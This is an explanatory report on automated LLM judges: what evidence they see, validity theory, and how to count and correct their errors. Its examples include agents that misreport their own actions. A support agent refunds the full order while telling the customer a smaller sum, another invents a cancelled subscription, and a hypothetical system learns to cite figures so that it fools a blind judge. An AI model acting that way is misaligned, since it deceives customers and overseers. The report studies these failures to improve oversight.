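# Automated judges that cannot see the evidence: what their scores measure

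## What automated judges are shown when they grade

An automated judge is a model or program that reads the output of an AI system and returns a score, a verdict or a preference. Most automated judges today are large language models with a grading prompt, and they do work that used to need paid human readers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) attributes their spread to low cost, scale, flexibility and close agreement with human scores. Much of the early evidence for that agreement came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

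A person can usually choose between two chatbot answers just by reading them, but many of the outputs that automated judges now grade have to be checked against other evidence. Checking a description of a photograph requires the photograph, and checking a claim to have refunded a customer requires the payment record. A judge that isn't given this evidence still returns a score, and the score doesn't show that the evidence was missing.

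### The usual formats

Zheng and colleagues set out three arrangements that people still use, alone or combined.

In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) writes this as J(a), where J is the judge and a is the answer. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and has slots for only the question and the response. The prompt supplies nothing to check accuracy against, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

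In pairwise comparison, J(a, b), the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected these verdicts to be more stable than absolute scores, which can shift when the judge model changes, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. A second answer also doesn't give the judge evidence to check either answer against. If both misdescribe the same photograph, the judge can still only pick one or declare a tie.

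In reference-guided grading, J(a, r), the judge also gets a reference answer r, which the test's makers accept as good. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, receives the task, a reference solution and the solution to be graded, and scores up to ten aspects of the last, from the correctness of the result to the terminology. A rubric similarly gives the judge a list of criteria to mark as met or unmet. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), benchmarks of instruction following, research replication and medical chat have all adopted rubrics. A reference or rubric can help a great deal, but it gives the judge someone else's conclusions from the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

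### Request, evidence, output, outcome

A judge's view is everything it is given when it grades one item. The view may include any or all of four things. The request is what the user asked for. The evidence is whatever determines whether the output is right: the image, the source document, the system's instructions, or the results its tools returned. The output is what the system produced, usually text. The real outcome is the state of the world afterwards. For a system that takes actions, the outcome is part of the evidence, but it is named separately here because a judge can be shown every document in a case without being shown what actually happened.

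*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk and plants faults in otherwise correct runs. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds the whole order total although the rules authorised a smaller sum, and its reply to the customer states the smaller sum. A judge that reads only the request and the reply sees an ordinary request and the reply a correct run would give. It does not see the tool calls or the money that left the account, which is where the fault lies.

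What an automated judge receives depends on who built the check. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes the common cases. A general-purpose judge gets the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference. A grounding check, which teams build for systems that answer from retrieved documents, also gets those documents. Standard templates have no place for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the policy the system had to follow or the tools it called. Similarly, the default grader in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, receives the original input, a grading criterion and the final answer. It gets the rest of the conversation only if the person running the test switches that on, according to the tool's documentation (UK AISI, *Model Grading*).

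Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about images and videos. Their judge gets the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the candidate's answer, but by default no image or video. They argue that every criterion can be graded against the reference answer, and that leaving the picture out "keeps the judge from re-adjudicating perception". This is a reasonable concern, because the judge, Claude Opus 5, got only 30.5% of the questions right when it took the test itself, against 93.1% for people, and would often have misread the images or videos. But without them, the grades depend entirely on the reference answers. Guo and colleagues put each task through three rounds of human review and discarded about 85% of those drafted.

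The table gives the common arrangements in rough form. Individual benchmarks differ.

| What the judge grades | What it usually sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about an image or video | Question, reference answer, rubric, answer | The image or video |
| Answers from retrieved documents | Question and answer; in a grounding check, the documents as well | The documents, unless it is a grounding check; the system prompt |
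| Research reports | Question, report, often a rubric | The pages that the report cites |
| Tool-using agents | Request and final reply | Tool calls, their results, the final state |
| Responses to harmful requests | Request, response, a fixed criterion | Whether the instructions in the response would work |
| Alignment transcripts | The conversation, sometimes with tool calls | Whatever happened outside the transcript |

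What graders are given varies most in tests of agents. Some benchmarks use a program to compare the final state of a database with the correct one, which detects a wrong refund but not a check the agent skipped. Tests of harmful requests tend to apply the same grading question to every item because, as UK AISI notes, refusal tests often have no correct answers for individual items.

Readers of a published score can't always tell what the judge was shown. Chehbouni and colleagues propose a 45-question checklist for anyone who reports results from an automated judge. It covers the model, its settings and the parts of the prompt, including references and input. Using it would improve most papers, but no question explicitly covers what the judge was not shown.

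### One answer, with and without its source

Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that assistants wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the errors. Someone asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the three passages it had retrieved gave no basis for working out the cost. The annotators marked this reply as contradicting the source.

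Kumar and colleagues then showed a judge nothing but this reply and had it look for errors three separate times. The judge found none each time, so its verdict was reliable in the sense that it repeated, but it was wrong. The error is easy to miss because the answer is fluent and careful, and declining to guess is what a good assistant does when its sources are silent.

The same judge then received the three passages along with the answer. This time it flagged the answer and pointed to the first passage, which put the cost of a second-floor addition at $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly as much as $400 to $500.

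A price range per square foot is not quite an average cost, so a lenient reader might accept the assistant's answer. But no one can assess that without the passages. The same answer would have been good if the passages had contained no prices, so its wording alone can't settle whether it is good. A judge's training might well have covered what builders charge, but that wouldn't show whether these three passages included the figure. The first test also withheld the user's question, but the question contains no prices.

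A blind judge grades without seeing the evidence, and an informed judge is the same model shown the evidence as well. Because the model stays the same, comparing the two isolates the effect of seeing the evidence.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

One answer can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Measuring that requires running the judge on many items that people have already labelled with the evidence in hand, and counting how often the problem occurs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical judge that passes every response.

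| Judge | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Acceptable responses flagged | Acceptable responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 |
| B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 83 | 0 | 917 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the judge flags. Judge A flags 63 of 83 (0.76) and judge B flags 47 of 83 (0.57). The false-positive rate is the share of faultless items that the judge flags. A flags 133 of 917 (about 0.15) and B flags 69 of 917 (about 0.08). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of faultless items passed, which is 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B. The judge that passes everything scores 0 on the first share and 1 on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the level of chance.

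Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would reverse their ranking. Judge A is right on 84.7% of responses, judge B on 89.5%, and a judge that never reports a fault on 91.7%. Faults are rare in this set, as they are in most safety tests, so a judge can score well without ever reporting one.

Is A really better than B? If every false alarm costs an hour of somebody's time, perhaps not. The argument of Collot and colleagues starts from what people mostly use judges for, which is comparing models by how often each one misbehaves. The rate that a judge reports mixes its hits with its false alarms:

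reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose one model breaks the policy in 2% of its responses and another in 10%. Judge A will flag about 16% of the first model's responses and 21% of the second's. Both figures are far too high, and the true gap of 8 points has shrunk to about 5. The gap is multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.61, which is the same quantity as balanced accuracy on a different scale. This assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both models, which it may not. When recall equals the false-positive rate, the factor is zero, and every model gets the same reported rate however often it breaks the policy. Such a judge can still have high recall because it flags many responses.

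### Absent, unused, or beyond the judge

A judge's balanced accuracy may be near 0.5 because the judge wasn't shown the evidence, because it was shown the evidence but failed to use it, or because it lacks the skill to use it. Each cause needs a different fix, but all three appear in the counts as misses and false alarms, so readers can't tell from the score which one is responsible.

The second-floor answer is a case of absence, and so is a refund that an agent issues without the required eligibility check. In Mohammadi's support-desk example, the reply to the customer is word for word the same whether or not the agent checks, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the two cases apart, even with a better model.

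Judges can also fail to use evidence they are shown. Mohammadi had a mid-sized judge, with 14 billion parameters, read every step of each run and told it to check the steps one by one. Fifty of the runs followed the procedure correctly but ended with an invented promise to the customer. One reply closed with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It missed 41 of the 50 promises, and in 11 of those misses it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with summaries of long documents. Adding the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, while evidence helped far more on most of their other material. They suspect that the judge could not use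 such a long source.

Mohammadi also tried a smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters and the same full view. It flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 that had no fault, for a recall of 0.99 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.5. On 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it also named the exact step where the fault was, so it was picking up some of the evidence. Mohammadi points out that testing one model with one prompt can't show whether the judge was weak or badly instructed.

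A judge can also have the skill it needs and fail to apply it. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when they asked it separately but misjudged when it was shown other models' answers. In 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times with a prompt that had it reason step by step, and 3 times when given a reference answer. The 14 errors were not due to missing information, because the question contained everything needed to work out the answer.

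Researchers can tell these deficits apart by adding the evidence, rewording the instruction, or swapping the model while keeping everything else the same. Mohammadi did the first two with the 14-billion-parameter judge. When it could see the steps and was told to check them, it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, so it had missed those faults because the evidence was missing. It missed most of the invented promises whichever instruction it was given, and it is still unknown whether a better prompt or a better model would catch them.

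## What it means for a judge's score to be valid

Nobody can count a judge's mistakes until they decide what its score is supposed to measure. A grading prompt may ask for "accuracy" or "safety", but the number the judge returns may track something else. Psychologists and educational testers have argued about this problem since the 1950s, because they also measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability. They use the term "construct" for the property a score is meant to measure. Validity is how well evidence and argument support reading the score as a measure of that construct. Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated measurements.

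### Constructs and criteria

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Testers often validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outside measure they already trusted. That works for an employer who only wants to predict output and can wait to see it. Cronbach and Meehl were interested in cases where no criterion is good enough. Their example is a test of "compulsive rigidity" that counts dots on a standard figure, with psychiatrists' ratings as the criterion. A psychiatrist might rate an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Such ratings may be no better than the dot counts, and agreement between the two would show only that they share some common factor.

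Automated judges are usually checked against human ratings, which serve the same purpose as the psychiatrist's judgment in the earlier example. A person who read the answer about second-floor building costs without the three retrieved passages might well have approved it, as the blind judge did, and the two would have agreed even though both were wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a construct against a whole network of predictions. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should correlate with sweating palms before bad news and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but have little to do with social class. Similarly, a factual accuracy judge's score should fall when someone puts a false figure into an answer and stay the same when someone only rewords a sentence. Researchers do run such tests. The score should also change when the source changes and the answer doesn't, but a blind judge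 cannot meet that prediction.

Human raters need not always be the final standard. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their own sense of hot and cold, and that it later replaced that sense as the standard. It did so because it made many other observations more regular, such as the melting points of materials. An informed judge could likewise turn out better than hurried annotators, but showing this would take more than agreement with them.

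### Two ways a score can go wrong

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean and the actions people take based on them, not of the test itself. So we can't say whether a judge is valid until we know what its score is for. A blind judge's score for a customer-support reply might measure courtesy well but be useless for determining whether the customer got the right refund.

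Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also vary with things unrelated to the construct, as when a history test is so hard to read that it partly measures reading ability.

Missing evidence can cause both construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A judge that reads only the request and the reply, as in Mohammadi's support-desk example, leaves the payment out of its score, so the score underrepresents "handled the refund correctly". The judge still has to return a number, and if that number varies with the reply's length, polish or confidence, the variation is construct-irrelevant. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that applies validity theory to language-model judges,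 cites an example in which adding an apology to an unsafe text could lead safety judges to classify it as harmless.

Messick calls this variance "reliable", so repeating the measurement won't expose it. A judge that gives higher scores to apologetic wording will do so again the next time. The variance can make scores too high, which Messick calls irrelevant easiness, or too low, which he calls irrelevant difficulty. For example, a fluent falsehood can score too high, and a true report of something improbable can score too low if the judge has no record to check it against.

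### Must the construct cause the score?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued for a much simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Under this definition, validity doesn't depend on how people interpret or use the scores.

This standard is hard for a blind judge to meet. The reply about building costs would have been correct if its passages had contained no prices, but the judge reads the same text either way, so whether the reply is correct cannot affect its score. A blind judge can still detect some errors, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a claim that contradicts common knowledge, provided the judge has that knowledge. By the causal standard, the same judge can therefore be valid for some kinds of error and invalid for others.

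The two accounts differ when a score predicts a construct without responding to it. If the weaker models in a group both write worse and make more factual errors, a blind judge that responds only to the prose will rank the group roughly by accuracy. Under Messick's account, that correlation can count as evidence for using the score to rank those models. On the causal view, the judge predicts accuracy but does not measure it, and the prediction will fail once somebody trains a model to write better without making it more accurate. Messick also says that testers must keep checking whether a score's meaning holds in new groups and settings, so the two accounts differ less in practice than this example suggests. But developers train models on judges' scores, which makes the prediction likely enough to fail that it is worth asking first whether the construct affects the score.

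### Following one score to a decision

In work dating from the early 1990s, the psychometrician Michael Kane treated validity as an argument that people can check one step at a time. The tester writes down every inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then asks what supports each one. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for educators who use simulation, lists these inferences and the evidence that bears on them.

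In a hypothetical example, a judge reads a customer's request and an agent's reply, then scores the reply on whether the agent "handled the refund correctly". Because the average score over 500 cases is 9 out of 10, a manager lets the agent issue refunds without supervision.

| Step | What has to hold | The refund score |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score captures the key aspects of the performance | Fails: the judge never saw the payment |
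| Generalisation | Other cases from the same domain would give a similar result | May well hold: 500 cases is a large sample |
| Extrapolation | Results on the test reflect performance in real work | Unknown, and no help to a score that left out the payment |
| Decision | The score is a good enough reason for the action | Unsupported, because it rests on the first step |

We could also interpret the score as meaning only that the reply reads well. The scoring step then holds, and the argument fails at extrapolation, where the manager infers from a good reply that the payment is correct. Either way, the argument doesn't support the manager's decision.

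The primer lists agreement between raters and internal consistency as evidence for generalisation, the second step. A team could therefore add two more judges, find that all three agree, and strengthen that step without fixing a flaw in the first.

### The essay graders

Automated essay scoring had this problem well before language-model judges existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turned a few keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. Those programs relied largely on text features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and could not check whether a claim was true or an argument made sense.

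Much of the case for the programs rested on how closely their marks matched those of human readers. This was real evidence, because students who write longer essays with richer vocabulary often do write better ones, so the features and the construct went together in the essays used to test the programs. The BABEL generator produced essays that had the features without the construct, and their high marks show that a program could give a high mark without the quality it was supposed to measure. They don't show how often the programs misjudged ordinary students, who had no such generator.

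A current language model would immediately classify BABEL's output as nonsense, so automated judges have fixed that part of the problem. Judging whether a claim is true remains a problem when its truth depends on something outside the text.

### Why agreement and stability are not enough

Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) reviewed commonly cited papers on language-model judges and found that early work validated the judges mainly by checking how well their scores correlated with human scores. This is a test of convergent validity, meaning correlation with an existing measure of the same construct. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human scores are often a poor standard because researchers collect them with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

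The review's main example is SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries that many researchers use to test judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency, defined as the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested language-model judges on SummEval, only one gave the judge that definition. The scales also differed. One paper used 1 to 3, another tried both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and the third asked for a choice between two summaries or a mark out of 10. A correlation between human and automated "fluency" scores is hard to interpret when the humans and the judge answered different questions. The example shows that a judge's scores can correlate with human scores before anyone has settled what either set measures, though the review is selective and doesn't measure how common this is.

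Stability has a similar weakness. A score needs some reliability, because one that varies at random can't measure anything well. But Cronbach and Meehl warned that whether stability supports a score's validity depends on the theory of the construct, and that "high internal consistency may lower validity".

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives a numerical demonstration. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by inserting or leaving out sentences from ten-line checklists, so the correct verdict on every line was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which lines each answer met. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.7% of its verdicts on those were wrong. Zhu computed a standard measure of internal consistency called KR-20:

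KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / s²)

Here K is the number of checklist lines, p is the share of answers marked as meeting a given line, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The value is high when answers marked as meeting one line tend to be marked as meeting the others, whether or not those marks are correct.

The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a value of 0.52 does not show that a judge is poor. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved the coefficient from about 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. Two other borrowed statistics, both easily mistaken for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right, were only 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85 for the correct verdicts.

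The judge's KR-20 was also higher because its errors clustered within particular questions and answers. It was 0.52, whereas the same number of errors scattered at random would have brought it down to about 0.47. Almost all the errors were wrong acceptances: the judge accepted 10.4% of the lines that an answer did not meet and rejected 0.1% of those it did. Detecting this pattern requires the correct labels. The study has one judge and only 13 usable questions, so it can't show how closely the two coefficients would match elsewhere. The main point doesn't depend on that, because the KR-20 formula has no term for the judge.

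If three judges read the same reply and none of them sees the payment record, their agreement can come only from the reply or from assumptions they share. Agreement with a fourth judge that had read the record would be much stronger evidence that the scores are valid.

### A report of an error, counted as an error

A judge can have the relevant facts and still measure the wrong construct. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip. One wrote the daily itinerary, one handled bookings and one advised on weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each received the full output of the other two.

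A judge received six true facts about the trip and one agent's output, and flagged each fact that the output contradicted. It was told to count any incompatible statement as a contradiction. The score was the share of the six facts flagged, and it rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with broadcasting. The obvious reading was that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates, and Rodrigues had concluded this from an earlier version of the experiment in a June 2026 preprint.

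Suppose the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona. The planner has caught the error, but the judge flags the sentence because it contains the wrong destination. The judge is measuring how often wrong values appear in the text, although its score is meant to measure how often agents assert them.

Rodrigues had three judges from three companies label the saved outputs again, fact by fact. They separated wrong values that an agent asserted as its own from values that it only attributed to another source. Every mention falls into one of the two groups, so for any comparison:

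change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

| Share of facts, by majority of three judges | No messages | Broadcast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value only attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value mentioned in either way | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

The fall in assertions is too small to distinguish from zero. The whole increase came from attributions. The planner and the adviser produced 50 outputs under broadcasting. By majority label, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else, one gave the right destination, and none asserted the wrong destination.

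Rodrigues also calculates how large this effect could get. The two teammates wrote five of every eight graded outputs, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and its airport. If every teammate output had reported both wrong values and none had adopted them, the score would have risen by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. The teammates' reports actually added 0.204.

This error is a bias, so more trials would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the judge had misread outputs at random and equally often in both conditions, the comparison would have been less precise, and more trials would have helped. Some of the judge's errors were nearly constant. With no messages, it flagged the trip length in all of the planner's outputs, though the planner asserted a wrong length in only 5%. An error of that kind largely cancels when one condition is subtracted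 from the other. The error over the destination did not cancel, because broadcasting caused it: agents can only report a teammate's mistake after seeing it. The formula for reported rates given earlier assumes that a judge errs equally often on the things it compares, and that assumption fails for these two conditions.

The booking agent asserted its wrong destination in 96% of its outputs without messages. With broadcasting, it did so in 80% and reported the conflict in the other 20%. A count of mentions doesn't register this improvement, so a team that used such a score to choose between designs would favour agents that don't report disagreements.

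One doubt about the corrected result is that the experiment's prompts told agents to flag conflicts, which invites the behaviour that the first judge penalised. Rodrigues removed those invitations in new trials in November 2026, and broadcasting still increased mentions of wrong values. It is less clear whether broadcasting slightly changes assertions. In the new trials with the original prompts, assertions fell by 0.051 when two Claude judges had to agree on a label and rose by 0.016 when either judge's label was enough. Other combinations of judge, prompt and agent also gave small increases, mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, compared with the increase of 0.265 found using the first judge.

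All of these labels come from language models. The three judges agreed substantially on what counted as an assertion (0.763, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Rodrigues describes this as evidence of reliability, not validity. The plan sets aside 120 outputs for a person to label, but that work is not yet done.

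## What can be inferred when the evidence is hidden

Even without an experiment, logic can partly establish how far a blind judge's verdict can depend on evidence it never saw.

### Two cases with the same view

In Mohammadi's support-desk example, a judge that reads only the request and the reply gets the same input from a correct run as from one that skips the eligibility check, so it can't treat them differently.

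1. The judge computes its verdict from its view and, if it samples its output at random, from a random seed. Write the verdict as g(view, seed).
2. Both runs have the same view, so with the same seed they get the same verdict.
3. The seeds come from the same distribution for both runs, so every possible verdict is equally likely for both.

This holds for any g, whether it is a small model, the best model in the world or a vote among fifty models. Asking the judge to reason for longer or to state its confidence only replaces one g with another. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves more generally that anything an agent computes from what it perceives is constant across inputs it can't tell apart. The proof assumes the judge carries no memory from one item to the next.

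If the judge flags each of the two runs with probability a, its recall and false-positive rate on the pair are both a, so its balanced accuracy is (a + 1 − a)/2, or 0.5. Its paired discrimination, the flag rate on faulty items minus the flag rate on the faultless versions of the same items, is zero. A stricter prompt can raise a, which makes misses less likely and false alarms more likely, but the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

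Information theory has a more general form of this limit, the data-processing inequality. If the evidence can affect the verdict only through the view, then

I(evidence; verdict) ≤ I(evidence; view)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the view carries no information about whether the agent checked eligibility, the verdict carries none either. Kumar and colleagues use this inequality to explain why blind judges miss errors. They didn't estimate any of the quantities in it, so it doesn't tell us how low a blind judge's accuracy has to be on their material.

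A view can be sufficient without including all the evidence. Kumar and colleagues' condition is that, for any output, two bodies of evidence that look the same in the view must deserve the same verdict. For a refund, the view might need the sum authorised, the sum paid and the eligibility check, but not the rest of the customer's account.

### Background knowledge, search and tools

A blind judge can still use common knowledge to reject an answer that puts Paris in Spain. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the judge learned in training where Paris is, and that fact is the same for every item, so there is no second case in which the same answer is right. Background knowledge helps much less when the evidence is specific to one item, as the passages about building costs were.

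If the judge searches for the page that a report cites, the page becomes part of what it sees, and two cases that looked the same before may now look different. But a web search won't return a private payment record. A database query can also bring in new evidence. A calculator may help a judge that is bad at sums, but it only works on what the judge already has, so it can't help the judge tell apart two cases that look identical.

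A log of what the agent did may not give the judge enough evidence. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can answer a yes-or-no question about events only if the record's contents determine the answer. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents in a deal room and another sends messages to a trading desk. The rules allow both actions, and a log of actions, times and permissions lists both. The company needs to know whether information from the deal room reached the desk, but the log could be the same either way. Answering that requires a record of where the messages' content came from and labels marking the source as confidential. Proof that nobody has altered the log doesn't supply either one. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but hasn't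 reported results, so how often real logs lack the necessary information is still unknown.

### The best score a blind judge can give

In the extreme case, right and wrong outputs look identical to a judge that cannot see the evidence. More often, an output contains clues about whether it is right, which the judge can use. For example, a model that lacks an answer may write more vaguely than one that has it.

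Let an answer's quality be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among all the answers that share a given view, let m be the share that are right. If the judge gives each of them the score s, its average squared error is

m(1 − m) + (s − m)²

The first term doesn't depend on the score, and the second is zero when s equals m. So the best blind score is the expected quality given the view. A score of 0.8 then means that 80% of the answers that look like this one are right. The score applies to the whole group, so the wrong answers in it also get 0.8.

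Suppose a system, X, cites a figure in half of its answers. Those answers are right 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The judge can't check the figures, but it has learned these rates, so it gives 0.8 to answers that cite a figure and 0.5 to the rest. The average score is 0.65, which matches X's actual accuracy of 65%.

Now give the same judge a system, Y, that also cites a figure in half of its answers but often invents it.

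| System | Answers citing a figure | Citing answers that are right | Other answers that are right | Average blind score | All answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.65 | 65% |
| Y | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0.65 | 45% |
| Z | 100% | 50% | none | 0.80 | 50% |

Y gets the same average score as X, although its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower. System Z has learned to cite a figure every time, is right half the time, and gets the highest score of the three.

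The judge is still of some use on X. Suppose it has to pass or flag each answer, and it flags those without a figure. In every 100 answers, it catches 25 of the 35 wrong ones but also flags 25 of the 65 right ones. Its recall is 0.71, its false-positive rate is 0.38, and its balanced accuracy is 0.66, which is better than chance. On Y, the same rule catches 25 of 55 wrong answers and flags 25 of 45 right ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.45, which is worse than flagging at random.

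### Correcting a flag rate

If the judge's error rates are known, it seems that we should be able to allow for them. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the formula given earlier for a judge's reported rate gives

reported rate − false-positive rate = (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

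Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges and adds confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way as above, but for the share of positive labels rather than the share of faults.

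Judge A in the comparison by Collot and colleagues had a recall of 0.759 and a false-positive rate of 0.145. If it flags 15.7% of a model's responses, the corrected estimate is (0.157 − 0.145)/(0.759 − 0.145), or about 2%, which makes the raw rate about eight times the corrected estimate.

The smaller the denominator, the less the corrected figure can be trusted. A one-point change in the raw rate moves the estimate by 1/(recall − false-positive rate) points. Kumar and colleagues measured a recall of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 0.80 for a blind judge, so a one-point change moves its estimate by 1/0.13, or 7.7 points. The same judge, once informed, had rates of 0.84 and 0.31, and a one-point change moves its estimate by 1.9 points. The blind judge has the higher recall, but it flags so much faultless text that its flags carry little information.

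Suppose 30% of the items are faulty and each version of the judge grades 500 of them. The blind judge flags about 84%, and the corrected estimate of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 25 points either side because of sampling error. The informed judge's interval is about 8 points either side. Both intervals assume that the error rates are exactly right. If the blind judge's false-positive rate were 0.78 rather than 0.80, the same raw rate would give a corrected estimate of 39%. With a false-positive rate of 0.80, a raw rate below 80% would give a negative estimate.

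When recall equals the false-positive rate, the denominator is zero and the correction cannot be computed. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accordingly assumes that the judge does better than random guessing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a batch of work by a deployed transaction agent on which the judge reported a fault rate of 0%. The paper concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from such a report without independent human labels, because a judge that never flags anything would report 0% however many faults there were.

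*Catching One in Five* bases its recall figure of about 0.2 on patterns of failure, whereas the reported rate is based on single turns of a conversation. The formula needs both in the same unit, so the paper offers its corrected figures only as a rough illustration.

### Error rates from another model

Measuring a judge's recall and false-positive rate once and reusing them for each new model saves money on human labels, but it can give the wrong fault rate. For example, the judge flags half of system Y's answers. Correcting that figure with the recall (0.714) and false-positive rate (0.385) measured on system X gives an estimate of (0.50 − 0.385)/(0.714 − 0.385), or 35% wrong. That equals X's fault rate, but 55% of Y's answers are wrong.

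In general, if the judge's rates on the new model differ from the ones in the formula, the estimate is off by

(true rate × change in recall + (1 − true rate) × change in false-positive rate) / (old recall − old false-positive rate)

This rearranges a result from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator is the same as before, so a judge that barely beats chance magnifies any mismatch.

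Fiedler tested the problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge, Mistral Large, then read each question and the model's reasoning, without the letter the model finally chose, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. These are the results for biology:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
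|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 35% | 40% |
| Right answers flagged | 25% | 1% |
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Accuracy from raw verdicts | 0.699 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 |

Gemma was better than Qwen by about 5 points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates measured on Qwen alone widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 that wrongly ruled out a tie. Most of the error arose because the judge flagged a quarter of Gemma's right answers but almost none of Qwen's.

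Using the judge's error rates on Gemma's own answers removed the confident mistake. But the judge was close to chance on those answers, so the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 1.

Biology was the worst of the four subjects that Fiedler reports, and other benchmarks may behave better. A judge's error rates would carry over safely to a new model if the judge's verdicts depended only on whether an answer is right. But a blind judge's verdicts depend on how an answer looks, and a new model's mistakes may look different from the old one's.

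*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge's error rates came from a labelled set that included no pairs from two human reviewers, but the paper applied those rates to such pairs and called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

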